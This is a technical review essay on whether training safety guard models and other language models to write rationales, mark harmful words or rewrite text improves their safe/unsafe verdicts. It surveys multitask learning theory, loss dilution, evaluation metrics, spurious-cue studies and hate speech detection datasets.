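# Whether teaching a safety model to explain and rewrite improves its judgments

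## What a guard model is taught, and how extra outputs could help or harm

A guard model labels text as safe or unsafe on behalf of another model. It usually checks each prompt before a chatbot receives it, or each reply before the user sees it. The label it gives a prompt or reply is its verdict. Developers mostly build guard models by fine-tuning, which means taking a language model already trained on general text and training it further on labelled prompts and replies. The family in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) is typical. Its text-generating models have 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on about 1.19 million examples. They give each prompt or reply a severity level (safe, controversial or unsafe) and a harm category such as violence or self-harm. For replies, they also label whether the chatbot refused.

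When a guard model judges text unsafe, the simplest systems block it and return a fixed refusal. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes a softer approach, in which the system adds the guard's label and explanation before the user's prompt as a warning, then lets the chatbot answer.

Many guard models now learn to produce auxiliary outputs, meaning anything besides a verdict, usually in the hope that this will make their verdicts more accurate. General machine learning gives some reasons to expect an improvement, and roughly as many to expect the opposite.

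### One item and four outputs

Take the prompt "Write a note telling my neighbour I'll burn his car if he parks here again." A guard model with every common auxiliary output would return something like this:

| Output | For this prompt |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Unsafe |
| Rationale (a written explanation of the verdict) | The user wants a message that threatens to destroy a neighbour's car. A threat meant to frighten a particular person is unsafe, whatever the quarrel behind it. |
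| Localization (the words that make the text harmful) | "I'll burn his car" |
| Rewrite (a safe version that keeps what it can of the meaning) | Write a note telling my neighbour I'll report his car if he parks here again. |

A verdict of safe or unsafe carries one bit. The other outputs require more detail, and developers differ on how much. For localization, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, train a guard to list the harmful words or phrases in an unsafe prompt. *PGuard* (2026) instead labels segments of text, on the grounds that a label for the whole sample does not show where the risk lies and that labelling every token (a word or piece of a word) costs too much. Rewriting also requires some localization. To rewrite a threatening message about a parking dispute, for example, the model has to change the threat and leave the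 dispute alone. The guard in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) first finds the high-risk words, then masks them and fills the gaps with text that fits a safe label.

A model can also reach the right verdict on this prompt for a bad reason. If most training prompts that contain "neighbour" happen to be threats, the word is a spurious cue: it predicts the label without determining it. The Qwen Team pairs "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" in its data so that the model does not learn to treat the verb "make" as a sign of danger. Auxiliary outputs might also help, because a model that must mark "I'll burn his car" needs features that identify the threat, but it may not use those features for the verdict.

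### How one model learns several outputs

The oldest layout is a shared encoder with separate heads. The encoder turns the text into vectors, and each head, a small output layer, maps those vectors to one kind of label. Training minimizes a sum such as

L = L(verdict) + w · L(auxiliary),

where each L is a loss, a number that falls as predictions improve, and w sets how much the auxiliary task counts. Developers fix w by hand or let training adjust it. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, puts three heads on one encoder, for harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals, and simply adds their losses. Localization fits this layout well, since a further head can label every token. How far the tasks touch depends on what training may change. In *PGuard* the backbone, the large pretrained part, stays frozen while a small added module learns, so the extra labels cannot improve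 or damage the backbone's own features.

Guard models that generate text can instead put all their outputs into one sequence. Each token depends only on the tokens before it, so the order determines whether a rationale can affect the verdict. *HazardAuditor* (2026), like the widely imitated GuardReasoner, trains a guard to write its explanation first and then give a verdict that depends on it. *ThinkGuard* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reverses the order, giving the label in one turn of a conversation and the critique in the next, so a user in a hurry can stop after the label. A rationale that comes after the label cannot affect the verdict on the current item, and can improve verdicts only by changing the model's weights during training. *OmniGuard* (2025) also places its critique after the verdict, yet describes it as an intermediate representation of the decision, which is hard to reconcile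 with that order.

Another design uses rationales during training but not afterwards. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023), a study of language models in general, adds a [label] or [rationale] prefix to each input and trains the model to produce whichever the prefix names. The loss is the label loss plus a weighted rationale loss. After training, the model receives only the [label] prefix. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) trains safety heads and rationale text on one backbone, then uses only the heads. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) uses written rationales in the early stages of training, before the model compresses them into internal steps.

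### Why the verdict might improve

Transfer is the gain in performance on one task that comes from training on another. The simplest way it can happen is through shared features. Marking a threat and judging a prompt both require some internal representation of threats. If the verdict labels are too few or too coarse for the model to learn a good representation from them alone, it may learn one from the marked words.

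A second argument concerns how much a model can learn from each example. *CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) makes this precise. ("CoT" is chain of thought, the intermediate steps that lead to an answer.) If a learner must choose among many candidate rules and reach an error rate below ε, the number of examples it needs from answers alone grows as d/ε, where d measures the size of the set of candidates. This is because a wrong rule that errs on one input in a hundred can be detected only about once in a hundred examples. When the learner also sees the steps, a quantity called the CoT information replaces ε in that formula. Each rule whose error exceeds ε has some probability of matching the true rule on both the answer and the steps, and the CoT information is the negative logarithm of the largest such probability.

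A guard that flags every prompt containing "burn" might therefore be wrong on 1% of prompts. If its steps would differ from the correct ones on half of all prompts, the quantity is −ln 0.5, about 0.69, compared with an ε of 0.01. The learner then needs roughly one-seventieth as many examples, provided no other bad rule matches the correct steps and answers more often. If the steps differ only where the answers differ, the quantity is −ln 0.99, about 0.01, and the steps don't reduce the number of examples needed.

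The theory assumes that the steps record how the true rule reaches its answer, but rationales for guard models seldom come from such a record. In *ThinkGuard* and in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026), a larger language model is given the correct label and writes a justification for it. That justification may name the feature that matters, or it may be boilerplate that would suit any threat. The seventyfold saving is therefore mathematically possible, but not guaranteed for any guard dataset.

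The remaining argument applies only when the guard writes its rationale before its verdict. Na points out that the guard writes the rationale from the prompt, so the rationale adds no information about the correct label. It could still make the label easier to compute, because each written token gives the model another pass over the material, and a request buried in a role-play inside a translation exercise might need several passes. Na doubts that ordinary moderation does, and regards it as a short, single-step labelling task. That seems right for the note to the neighbour, but less obviously so for a long policy with exceptions.

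### Why it might get worse

Interference, or negative transfer, occurs when training on one task worsens performance on another. The standard explanation is that the tasks' gradients conflict. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which small changes to the weights raise that loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. *Resolving Token-Space Gradient Conflicts* (2025) defines two gradients as conflicting when their dot product is zero or negative. If it is negative, a small training step based on one task's gradient alone raises the other task's loss.

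The closest measured analogue to a verdict with localization comes from images of aquatic species. *FISHER* (2026) tracks the cosine similarity between the gradients of a classification task and a segmentation task (marking regions of the image) at the last layer of a shared backbone. In both baseline models, the similarity repeatedly fell below zero, meaning the gradients conflicted. Much of the literature treats such conflicts as a main cause of interference between tasks, but *Resolving Token-Space Gradient Conflicts* reports that their role is still disputed. They may not cause lasting harm, since two tasks can conflict on some training steps and both still end up better off.

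Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) warn in *DT-Guard* that a guard fine-tuned mostly on long rationales can come to depend on writing them, and then perform poorly when operators ask for only a label. They therefore mix training targets with and without rationales.

The rationales may also be wrong. *VCORE* (2025) notes that machine-written chains of thought often contain hallucinated or misaligned tokens, and that standard training gives these the same weight as any others. Alderete and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint by Lee and colleagues in which training on chains written to reach a known answer cut accuracy by up to 27 percentage points on the hardest problems. Those were reasoning problems with checkable answers, so the figure does not carry over to moderation, but guard developers commonly produce rationales the same way.

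### Similarity and capacity

In *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020) analyzed when sharing between tasks helps, using a setting simple enough for proofs. Several linear regression tasks pass their inputs through one shared matrix with r columns, and each task then applies its own output weights. Transfer is positive if joint training gives better results on the target task's validation data than training on that task alone.

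Whether training on one task affects another depends first on capacity, which in the linear case is the number of shared columns, r. A single linear task needs only one column, so if r is at least the number of tasks, there is a joint optimum at which every task has exactly the solution it would have found by itself, and nothing transfers. With fewer columns the tasks have to share, which can help or hurt them. In a test of this rule on six text-classification tasks with an LSTM, an older kind of neural network for text, the shared network did best with a capacity of 100, whereas the best separate networks had capacities that summed to 1,205. Average accuracy rose from 82.6% to 85.1%, but it fell from 91.5% to 89.5% on judging whether a sentence is subjective and from 85.7% to 78.7% on sorting questions by type. Average accuracy across outputs can therefore rise while accuracy falls on the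 one output that matters, which for a guard model is the verdict.

Task similarity depends on both the angle between the tasks' ideal solutions and whether their inputs vary along the same directions, which the authors call task covariance. In a simulation, they held the solutions nearly parallel, with a cosine of about 0.96, and changed only the inputs. A source task with the same covariance as the target helped it, while one with a different covariance hurt it at first and helped only once the source had many more examples. They also show that when tasks have identical inputs but different labels, giving more weight to the task with clean labels reduces the damage from a task with noisy ones.

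Guard models often meet the condition on inputs automatically, since the verdict and the rationale concern the same texts. Rewrites and marked words are an exception because they usually exist only for unsafe items. The capacity result is harder to apply. The proofs cover linear models and a simple nonlinear one, and Wu and colleagues contrast this setting with networks that have far more parameters than they need. A guard with billions of parameters has enough capacity to keep its tasks separate, but fine-tuning may not find a solution that does so. In theory, the effect depends on task similarity, inputs, capacity and label noise, but experiments are needed to determine whether extra outputs help or harm.

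### Dilution

Putting the verdict and the rationale in one text sequence also reduces the verdict's weight in training, because standard fine-tuning averages the loss over all target tokens. With a 200-token rationale and a one-token verdict, the verdict gets 1/201 of the weight, or about 0.5%, compared with 100% in label-only training. Islam and colleagues raise this problem with ordinary fine-tuning of guard models that reason.

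The fraction 1/201 counts tokens, but some tokens contribute more to the training signal than others. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) finds that after training on long chains of thought, most tokens have little loss and a small tail supplies the main training signal. Suppose 180 of the 200 rationale tokens have near-zero loss and the other 20 have a loss of 1.5 each. The rationale's loss then adds up to about 30, and the verdict's loss of 0.69 is about 2% of the total. Alderete and colleagues saw an extreme case when they attached the same sentence to every verdict. The model learned the sentence within a few hundred steps, after which it added almost no loss. Training on the rationale can also build features that the verdict uses, so dilution is harmful only to the extent that this transfer fails.

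Several methods reduce how much a long rationale dilutes the verdict's share of the training loss. *HazardAuditor* gives the last 12 target tokens, which contain the verdict, four times the normal weight. After a 200-token rationale, this raises their share of the total weight from about 6% to about 19%. Islam and colleagues average the loss separately over the reasoning, the label, the marked phrases and the formatting, then add the averages with chosen weights, so a longer rationale no longer shrinks the label's share. Adding a separate label loss is not enough by itself. *ThinkGuard* adds one to its critique loss, but it writes the critique loss as a sum over tokens, so a long critique still outweighs the label.

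Shi, Kou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning*, first train a model on everything in the ordinary way, then continue training with only the answer tokens counted. On mathematics and question-answering tasks, this second stage raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 0.759 to 0.805. The gain is weaker evidence about dilution than it looks, because the score is 70% accuracy and 30% adherence to the output format, and because the second stage is also extra training. Training only on answer tokens from the start scored just 0.502 on the same model, which suggests that the rationale tokens also teach the model how to lay out its output.

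### Measuring the verdict

Most studies of guard models report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall on the unsafe class. For example, a guard might flag 110 prompts, 80 of them unsafe, in a test set with 100 unsafe and 900 safe prompts. Precision, the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe, is 80/110, or 73%. Recall, the share of unsafe prompts that the guard flags, is 80/100, or 80%. F1 is 2 × 80 / (110 + 100), or 76%.

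F1 depends on how common unsafe items are. If the same guard, with the same error rates, screens 1,000 prompts of which only 10 are unsafe, it catches 8, wrongly flags about 33, and its F1 drops to roughly 31%. For this reason, Alderete and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy, the mean of recall on safe items and recall on unsafe ones, which does not depend on the proportion of unsafe items.

Operators who screen millions of harmless prompts care more about false alarms. The guard above flags 30 of 900 safe prompts, a false-positive rate of 3.3%. Recall at 1% false positives is the share of unsafe prompts it would catch if the operator raised its threshold until it flagged at most 9 safe ones. This requires a score for each prompt, which *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) takes from the probabilities the model gives to the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" at the point where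 the verdict belongs. If 50 of the 100 unsafe prompts still score above the stricter threshold, recall at 1% false positives is 50%. Another guard with the same F1 might score its false alarms as high as its correct ones. Raising the threshold enough to remove 21 of the 30 false alarms would then remove most of the correct ones too, and recall might fall to 15%. Adding an auxiliary output could change a guard's scores in this way while leaving its F1 the same.

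### What a fair test has to hold fixed

Published guard models differ in their starting weights, size, training data and learning schedule as well as in whether they explain themselves. If a guard that explains itself beats one that doesn't, any of these differences could be the cause. A same-base comparison avoids this problem by using two models with the same starting weights, data and schedule, and training only one of them to produce the auxiliary output. Na builds such a comparison from GuardReasoner's public corpus of 127,465 examples, each with labels and a reasoning trace. One model learns to write the trace and then the labels, and the other learns to write only the labels.

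Even so, this kind of comparison can merge the effect of training on rationales with the effect of writing them in use. Suppose a label-only model has an F1 of 80, and a twin trained on rationales scores 83 when it gives its label immediately and 82 when it writes a rationale first. Training on rationales added three points, and writing them took away one. Anyone who compares only the label-only model with the twin that writes rationales sees a two-point gain and credits the written reasoning. Operators need to decide on the two separately, because training happens once, while writing rationales adds computation to every prompt. Liu and colleagues isolate the training effect by comparing variants trained with and without rationales, none of which write rationales in use. Guards that give the verdict first also isolate it, because a rationale written afterwards cannot change the verdict.

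When a model trained on longer targets improves, the gain might come from the extra tokens rather than their content. Alderete and colleagues test for this by replacing each reason with a fixed sentence of average length, or with a reason that belongs to another prompt. Across 15 runs that differed only in the random seed, the balanced accuracy of their small label-only text generator had a standard deviation of 2.0 points, and halving its learning rate raised the average by 1.67 points. Chance or tuning could therefore explain a reported gain of one or two points from a rationale if it is based on a single run at a single learning rate.

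## Language models trained to explain their answers, tested on misleading cues

The idea that explaining an example helps a learner ignore its accidental features predates neural language models. In the 1980s, researchers in explanation-based learning wrote programs that could generalize from a single example. Each program started with a domain theory, a formal and ideally complete set of rules about its subject. Given a chess position in which Black must lose the queen within two moves, the program used the rules to explain why. Most of the pawns played no part in the explanation, so the program discarded them and kept the general pattern.

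Neural networks have no domain theory, and nobody has a complete set of rules for recognizing a favourable film review or a threat, so later researchers asked people for explanations instead. In 2007 Zaidan and colleagues had readers highlight the passages in film reviews that would persuade someone to see the film or avoid it, and others have since done the same for hateful posts. These highlights are only extra training data and, unlike the chess program's derivation, do not prove that a label follows.

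### What marked words add to labels

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, trained "student" models to imitate a "teacher", which could be a person or another model. During training, some students also received the words that explained each of the teacher's labels. All students were then given new examples without explanations and scored on how often they agreed with the teacher.

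The student models used the marked words in one of two ways. Attention regularization adds a training penalty based on attention weights, which determine how much the model uses each word. The penalty, λ · KL(explanation ‖ attention), grows as the student's attention departs from an even distribution over the marked words. Multitask learning uses the same shared-encoder layout as a guard model with a localization head, without the attention penalty. The encoder here is BERT, a language model from 2018.

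Attention regularization improved accuracy more than multitask learning did on film reviews that people had labelled and highlighted. With 600 training reviews, accuracy was 75.5% for the label-only student, 75.2% with multitask learning and 81.5% with attention regularization. With 1,200 reviews, the figures were 81.1%, 82.5% and 84.0%. On question answering, multitask learning raised or lowered the score by at most one point at every training size.

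Multitask learning can help even when the marked words are chosen at random. Pruthi and colleagues trained an LSTM student on 4,000 reviews labelled by a BERT teacher. Marking the words to which the teacher paid most attention raised the student's agreement with the teacher from 71.1% to 78.1%, but marking random words raised it to 75.8%, about two-thirds of the gain. For a BERT student, marking random words gave only about a fifth of the gain.

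### Measuring reliance on spurious cues

Pruthi and colleagues scored their students on ordinary test data, where a model can do well by relying on a spurious cue that also holds in the test set. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) tested for such reliance directly in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They used six models of 140 to 774 million parameters from the BART, T5 and GPT-2 families. The two tasks were natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither, and answering multiple-choice commonsense questions. People had written rationales for both datasets.

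For each model and training size, Ross and colleagues compared training on labels alone with training to give the label and then a rationale. Because the label comes first, the rationale can affect it only through training. Both versions started from the same base model, but the comparison isn't exact because the rationale models saw each example twice, once with its rationale and once without. Early trials without the label-only copies did worse, perhaps because the models overfitted to writing rationales. The researchers tuned the learning rate for each setting and averaged results over five or ten random seeds, which took more than 700 training runs.

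They counted a word as a cue if its association with a label was more than two standard deviations from chance. In the inference data, "sleeping" was associated with contradiction, and heavy word overlap between the two sentences was associated with entailment. The inference data contained 3,496 such cues and the commonsense data only 43. They selected "easy" test items, where the cues point to the right answer, and "hard" ones, where the cues point to a wrong answer. For example, a pair containing "sleeping" would be hard if the second sentence did follow from the first. The more a model relies on cues, the larger the gap between its accuracy on easy and hard items.

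The inference task had three further tests. The first used items that a classifier gets wrong when it sees only the second sentence. The second used CAD, a set of examples that people edited to change the correct label. The third used HANS, a set built to detect models that rely on surface syntax.

### Small gains with little data, losses with more

With 1,000 inference examples, adding rationales changed accuracy as follows, in percentage points with standard errors:

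| Model | Label-only accuracy, full test | Change, full test | Change, hard items | Change in easy–hard gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 75.4% | +0.2 ± 0.2 | +1.4 ± 0.5 | −2.7 ± 1.7 |
| GPT-2 medium | 66.4% | +1.1 ± 0.7 | +3.6 ± 2.2 | −3.9 ± 4.0 |
| BART-large | 84.6% | +1.1 ± 0.2 | +2.0 ± 0.9 | −2.0 ± 1.9 |
| T5-large | 84.0% | +0.3 ± 0.2 | −0.4 ± 1.1 | +2.1 ± 2.3 |

Three of these models did better on hard items, but the gains are small. BART-large's two-point gain amounts to about seven more correct answers out of 333 hard items. None of the changes in the gap reaches twice its standard error. The edited examples in CAD give stronger evidence for BART-large, whose accuracy there rose by 1.75 points with a standard error of 0.34.

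Ross and colleagues trained on up to 100,000 inference examples and plot the results for larger training sets. With more data, the benefit of rationales reversed for BART-base and both GPT-2 models. With rationales, they did worse on the hard items and on those the second-sentence classifier gets wrong, and their easy–hard gaps widened. BART-large was not harmed in this way. The T5 models did worse on HANS with rationales at every training size, although T5-large's easy–hard gap narrowed with 5,000 examples or more.

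The commonsense results were less consistent. With all 7,598 training examples, rationales tended to hurt the smaller models and both T5 models but generally helped the large BART and GPT-2 models. Even when the models were trained on little data, most gains on hard questions were no bigger than their standard errors.

The reversal with more data remains unexplained. With 1,000 examples, many features may fit the labels, and a rationale can help the model choose among them. With 100,000, the model may be able to learn most of what the rationales contain from the labels alone, while some of its training still goes to writing them. That would explain why the benefit disappears, but not why the model relies more on the cues. The ordinary test score would not reliably reveal this increased reliance, because its correlation with some of the cue measures was only about 0.5.

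### Planting a cue and explaining first

In *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) obtained a more favourable result with planted cues. They selected 1,000 training examples so that a chosen feature matched the label perfectly. For instance, every offensive post might be long and every inoffensive one short. The test set did not have this pattern. The cues were sentence length, a present-tense verb, a plural noun, and membership of a cluster of similar texts. The models trained with explanations wrote the explanation before the answer.

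The table gives accuracy for the largest model, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, with the planted-cue columns averaged over the four cues.

| Task | No cue, label-only | No cue, rationale-first | Planted cue, label-only | Planted cue, rationale-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the plausible sentence | 97.0% | 95.6% | 91.9% | 91.7% |
| Checking facts | 84.2% | 85.0% | 69.1% | 79.1% |
| Natural language inference | 91.6% | 89.2% | 71.4% | 84.4% |
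| Detecting offensive posts | 79.0% | 75.0% | 67.9% | 70.4% |

Rationales greatly reduced the damage from misleading cues on fact checking and inference. On offensive posts, the task closest to a guard model's, they raised the score by 2.5 points when a cue was present but lowered it by 4 when there was none. In a further test on offensive posts, with username mentions as the cue, the rationale-first model scored 38.3% and the label-only model 42.6%. Both models' answers followed the "@" sign almost perfectly over the whole test set, although Ludan and colleagues open their paper with an example in which the rationale-first model resists this cue.

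Ludan and colleagues trained models to write an explanation before the answer, but did not test those models giving the answer alone. Their gains therefore combine the effect of training on explanations with the effect of writing one before answering.

### Model size and the order of the output

Larger models gained more in both studies. Ross and colleagues generally found that explanations helped the bigger model in each family more, or harmed it less. Ludan and colleagues found that explanations raised accuracy under planted cues by 6.9 points in the largest GPT-3 model but only 1.8 in the smallest, which has 2.7 billion parameters. The 13-billion-parameter version gained 95% as much as the largest. Without a cue, explanations lowered accuracy by 13.2 points in the smallest model and about 1.8 in the largest.

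Writing the explanation first probably causes part of the accuracy loss in small models. Both studies trained BART-base on about 1,000 inference examples with no planted cue. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 75.6% when the explanation came after the label, but fell from 85.6% to 46.2%, below chance on a two-way choice, when it came before. A small model that explains first has to base its answer on its own poor explanation. But the training schedules also differed. Ludan and colleagues stopped after four passes over the data, while Ross and colleagues allowed up to 50 and mixed in label-only copies, so too little training may account for some of the 39-point loss.

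### What the rationale contains

Writing any extra text might make models less prone to overfitting, so two groups tested whether irrelevant rationales also helped. Ross and colleagues shuffled the rationales among 1,000 inference examples. BART-large gained 2.0 points on hard items with the original rationales but lost 2.5 with the shuffled ones. Ludan and colleagues swapped explanations only between examples with the same label. Under planted cues on two tasks, the swapped explanations produced an average gain of 2.9 points, compared with 10.3 for the proper ones. Relevant content thus accounted for most of the benefit, though perhaps not all.

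The kind of explanation also mattered. For the commonsense questions, Ross and colleagues compared rationales that justify the right answer with rationales that reject the wrong ones. With 1,000 examples, justifying the right answer raised BART-large's accuracy by 2.2 points, while rejecting the wrong ones lowered it by 4.1. The rejections were about twice as long, but cutting them to the same maximum length did not remove the loss. GPT-2 medium was an exception and improved slightly with either kind.

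Most guard developers use machine-written rationales, so it matters whether people have to write them. Ludan and colleagues had GPT-3 write explanations from the correct labels, starting with ten human examples. Under planted cues, these explanations gained 8.3 points on fact checking and 10.1 on inference, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for human-written ones. Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* that rationales which don't support the answer, or add nothing to it, lead small models to learn spurious links between questions and answers.

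### Selecting the evidence before answering

Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, studied a form of localization in which one BERT encoder selects part of the text and a second answers from that part alone. If the first leaves out a misleading sentence, the second does not receive it. They trained on normal text and inserted misleading sentences only at test time. For example, they added "The tea looks horrible" to a beer review that described the beer favourably.

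When misleading sentences were inserted into beer reviews, an ordinary BERT classifier's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 59.5%, while a selecting model's fell only from 93.8% to 88.0%. On hotel cleanliness, the selecting model's accuracy fell further than the classifier's, from 94.0% to 59.3% compared with 99.5% to 79.3%, which shows that a selector can also rely on spurious cues. The sentences inserted into the hotel reviews used words such as "dirty" and "clean", and the selector picked those words 98.5% of the time, even when they described a car.

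Chen and colleagues also trained models on evidence that people had marked. In the version closest to a guard with a localization head, one encoder marks the evidence and answers from the full text. On fact verification, this training raised its accuracy from 90.7% to 91.9% on normal text but lowered it from 77.9% to 77.1% under attack. The training also increased the accuracy that the selecting model lost under attack, from 5.2 points to 8.8, because the model learned to select more of the inserted sentences as well as more of the true evidence.

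Training models to leave out random Wikipedia sentences reduced this problem. Under attack, the score of the selecting model trained on human marks rose from 81.4% to 86.1%, while that of the shared-encoder model, which still uses the full text, rose only from 77.1% to 78.7%. Better marking therefore helped more in the model whose answer depended on the marks.

### Why the answers differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the strength of the cue. Ludan and colleagues varied this strength for GPT-3 on inference, using text clusters as the cue. A strength of 0 means the cue has no correlation with the label, and 1 means the correlation is perfect. If the cue and the label each split the data evenly, a strength of 0.8 means the cue matches the right label 90% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points more or less accurate the rationale-first model was than the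 label-only model.

| Cue strength | Difference with 1,000 examples | Difference with 4,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −4.6 | −4.6 |
| 0.6 | −3.0 | −0.2 |
| 0.8 | +2.8 | +1.4 |
| 0.9 | +5.8 | +7.8 |
| 1.0 | +18.4 | +28.8 |

Rationales helped only when the cue was strong. The word "neighbour" in a guard model's training prompts would have to predict threats very reliably for the benefit of rationales to outweigh the loss in accuracy. Most natural cues, the kind Ross and colleagues worked with, are weaker than that.

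More data also has different effects in the two studies. When a planted cue is perfect, extra examples never contradict it, so they don't train the label-only model to stop relying on it. That model's accuracy under the perfect cue fell from 61.4% with 1,000 examples to 58.8% with 4,000. Natural datasets contain exceptions, and larger ones contain more. The studies also barely overlap in training size. Ludan and colleagues stopped at 4,000 examples, within the range where Ross and colleagues found most of their gains. To save money, they trained their 4,000-example models for one pass instead of four, at a higher learning rate. Their results therefore do not contradict the losses that Ross and colleagues saw in larger datasets.

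Chen and colleagues tested something different again, because their misleading sentences never appeared in training. A model that ignores a stray sentence about tea may still have learned in training a false association between long posts and offence.

### Larger models since

The models in these experiments are old; even the largest, GPT-3, dates from 2020. The Qwen Team's smallest guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, is within the size range Ross and colleagues tested, but it is built on a much newer base model. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025), Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues compared three newer training methods and found that stronger spurious cues often, though not always, reduced performance. They did not compare training with and without rationales.

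Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, made that comparison on a larger model, but they measured accuracy, not reliance on cues. They trained two versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with the same settings, using up to 20,000 examples for each of 18 tasks. One version learned to give a rationale before its answer, and the other was trained on labels only. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales, and the researchers kept only those that reached the correct answer. Training on rationales greatly improved arithmetic but lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 tasks. Changing the learning rate did not change which tasks gained or lost accuracy, and rationales still lowered accuracy on some tasks in a 13-billion-parameter model. On 12 tasks, however, the rationale-first model's confidence matched its accuracy better than the label-only model's did.

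Rationales helped more on harder tasks. Zhu and colleagues fitted a line relating the gain to label-only accuracy. Their plot shows a negative slope, but the printed formula has a positive one, which would mean that rationales help on every task. With a negative slope, rationales stop helping at a label-only accuracy of about 84%. The study did not test moderation, but if the line held there, a guard model that labels 90% of prompts correctly would lose accuracy by learning to reason before labeling.

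## Hate speech detectors trained on the words people marked

Hateful posts often name the group they attack, so a hate speech detector can learn to treat the name itself as a sign of hate. It then flags harmless posts that mention the group, including posts by its members. Training the detector on the words people marked as justifying each label might make it rely less on the name by teaching it what else makes a post hateful. The evidence that this training improves fairness is weak, although the experiments are usually read as showing that it improves fairness and explanations more than accuracy.

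### From highlighted words to attention targets

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) used word lists to collect 20,148 English posts from Twitter and Gab, a lightly moderated social network. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and named any groups it targeted. At least two of the three chose "hateful" for 5,935 posts, "offensive" for 5,480 and "normal" for 7,814. The researchers left out the other 919 posts, for which each worker chose a different label.

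For hateful and offensive posts, two or three workers also highlighted the words that justified the label. On average, they marked five or six of the roughly 23 tokens in a post. The three content words they marked most often in hateful posts were two slurs and an old spelling of "Muslims", which appear in 30% of those posts. Since the marked words often include the group's name, training a detector on them could also make it rely more on that name as a cue.

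Mathew and colleagues turn the marks into attention targets by scoring each word by the share of workers who marked it, then applying a softmax, which converts the shares into positive weights that add up to one. Suppose the shares in a five-word post are 0, 2/3, 1, 0 and 1/3. A plain softmax gives the third word a weight of 0.34 and each unmarked word 0.12, which is a weak contrast. Dividing the shares by a "temperature" of 0.2 before the softmax raises the third word's weight to 0.81 and lowers each unmarked word's to about 0.005. In a normal post, every word gets the same weight.

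The training loss is

L = L(label) + λ · L(attention), with L(attention) = −Σ tᵢ ln aᵢ,

where tᵢ is the target for word i, aᵢ is the model's attention to it, and λ sets how much the marks count. In BERT, aᵢ is the attention from a special token at the start of the post, whose vector the classifier uses to choose the label. Mathew and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.001 to 100, and 100 worked best. At that setting the marks dominate the loss. A model that spreads its attention evenly over 23 words has an attention loss of ln 23, or 3.1, which λ turns into about 310. Guessing evenly among three labels costs only ln 3, or 1.1.

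### How the bias scores work

The bias scores, which Borkan and colleagues developed in 2019, treat hateful and offensive posts as a single toxic class. Each score is an AUC, the probability that the model rates a random toxic post above a random normal one. Multiplied by 100, as in the tables below, 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The three scores differ in which posts they compare:

| Score | Toxic posts | Normal posts | What a low score means |
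|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup | Mention the group | Mention the group | The model confuses abuse of the group with harmless mentions |
| BPSN | Do not mention it | Mention the group | Harmless mentions of the group look too toxic |
| BNSP | Mention the group | Do not mention it | Abuse of the group looks too harmless |

BPSN (background positive, subgroup negative) comes closest to measuring whether a detector flags harmless posts for mentioning a group. But it measures ranking, so it does not give the share of harmless posts a detector would flag at a given threshold.

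Mathew and colleagues combine the scores for ten groups with a power mean, (Σ mᵖ / 10)^(1/p) with p = −5, which gives the most weight to the worst score. If nine groups score 80 and one scores 50, the ordinary mean is 77 but the power mean is 70. A group needed only 100 posts in the whole dataset to be included, and the test set is a tenth of the data, so a group might have only about ten test posts, and those could shift the combined score noticeably.

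### The first comparison

Mathew and colleagues trained two architectures with and without the marks, BERT and an older recurrent network with an attention layer:

| | Recurrent, labels only | Recurrent, with marks | BERT, labels only | BERT, with marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.0% | 69.8% |
| Subgroup | 65.3 | 69.1 | 76.2 | 80.7 |
| BPSN | 66.2 | 63.6 | 70.9 | 74.5 |
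| BNSP | 66.8 | 67.4 | 75.7 | 76.3 |
| Overlap of attention with marks (token F1) | 36.9 | 50.6 | 49.7 | 41.1 |

Accuracy rose by 0.8 points in both models, or about 15 more correct classifications among some 1,900 test posts. The claim that marks reduce bias rests mainly on the Subgroup score, which rose by about four points. Mathew and colleagues state that every bias score improved, but the recurrent network's BPSN score fell by 2.6 points. The explanation results also conflict. Training attention to match the marks brought the recurrent network's attention closer to them but moved BERT's further away.

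Mathew and colleagues report no repeated runs, and the models trained with marks had more possible settings, which gave more chances of a high score. They list nine combinations of learning rate and dropout (which limits overfitting) for label-only BERT. The version trained with marks adds six values of λ and three choices for the number of attention heads to train, which allows up to 162 combinations.

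### Separating the marks from the extra training

In *Why Is It Hate Speech?*, Kim, Lee and Sohn (2022) train the model on the marks before it learns any labels. Their method is called masked rationale prediction, where "rationale" means the marked words. BERT receives a post with the marks for half its words and predicts the marks for the rest. The researchers then replace the output layer and fine-tune the model on the labels. The model receives no marks during fine-tuning or in use.

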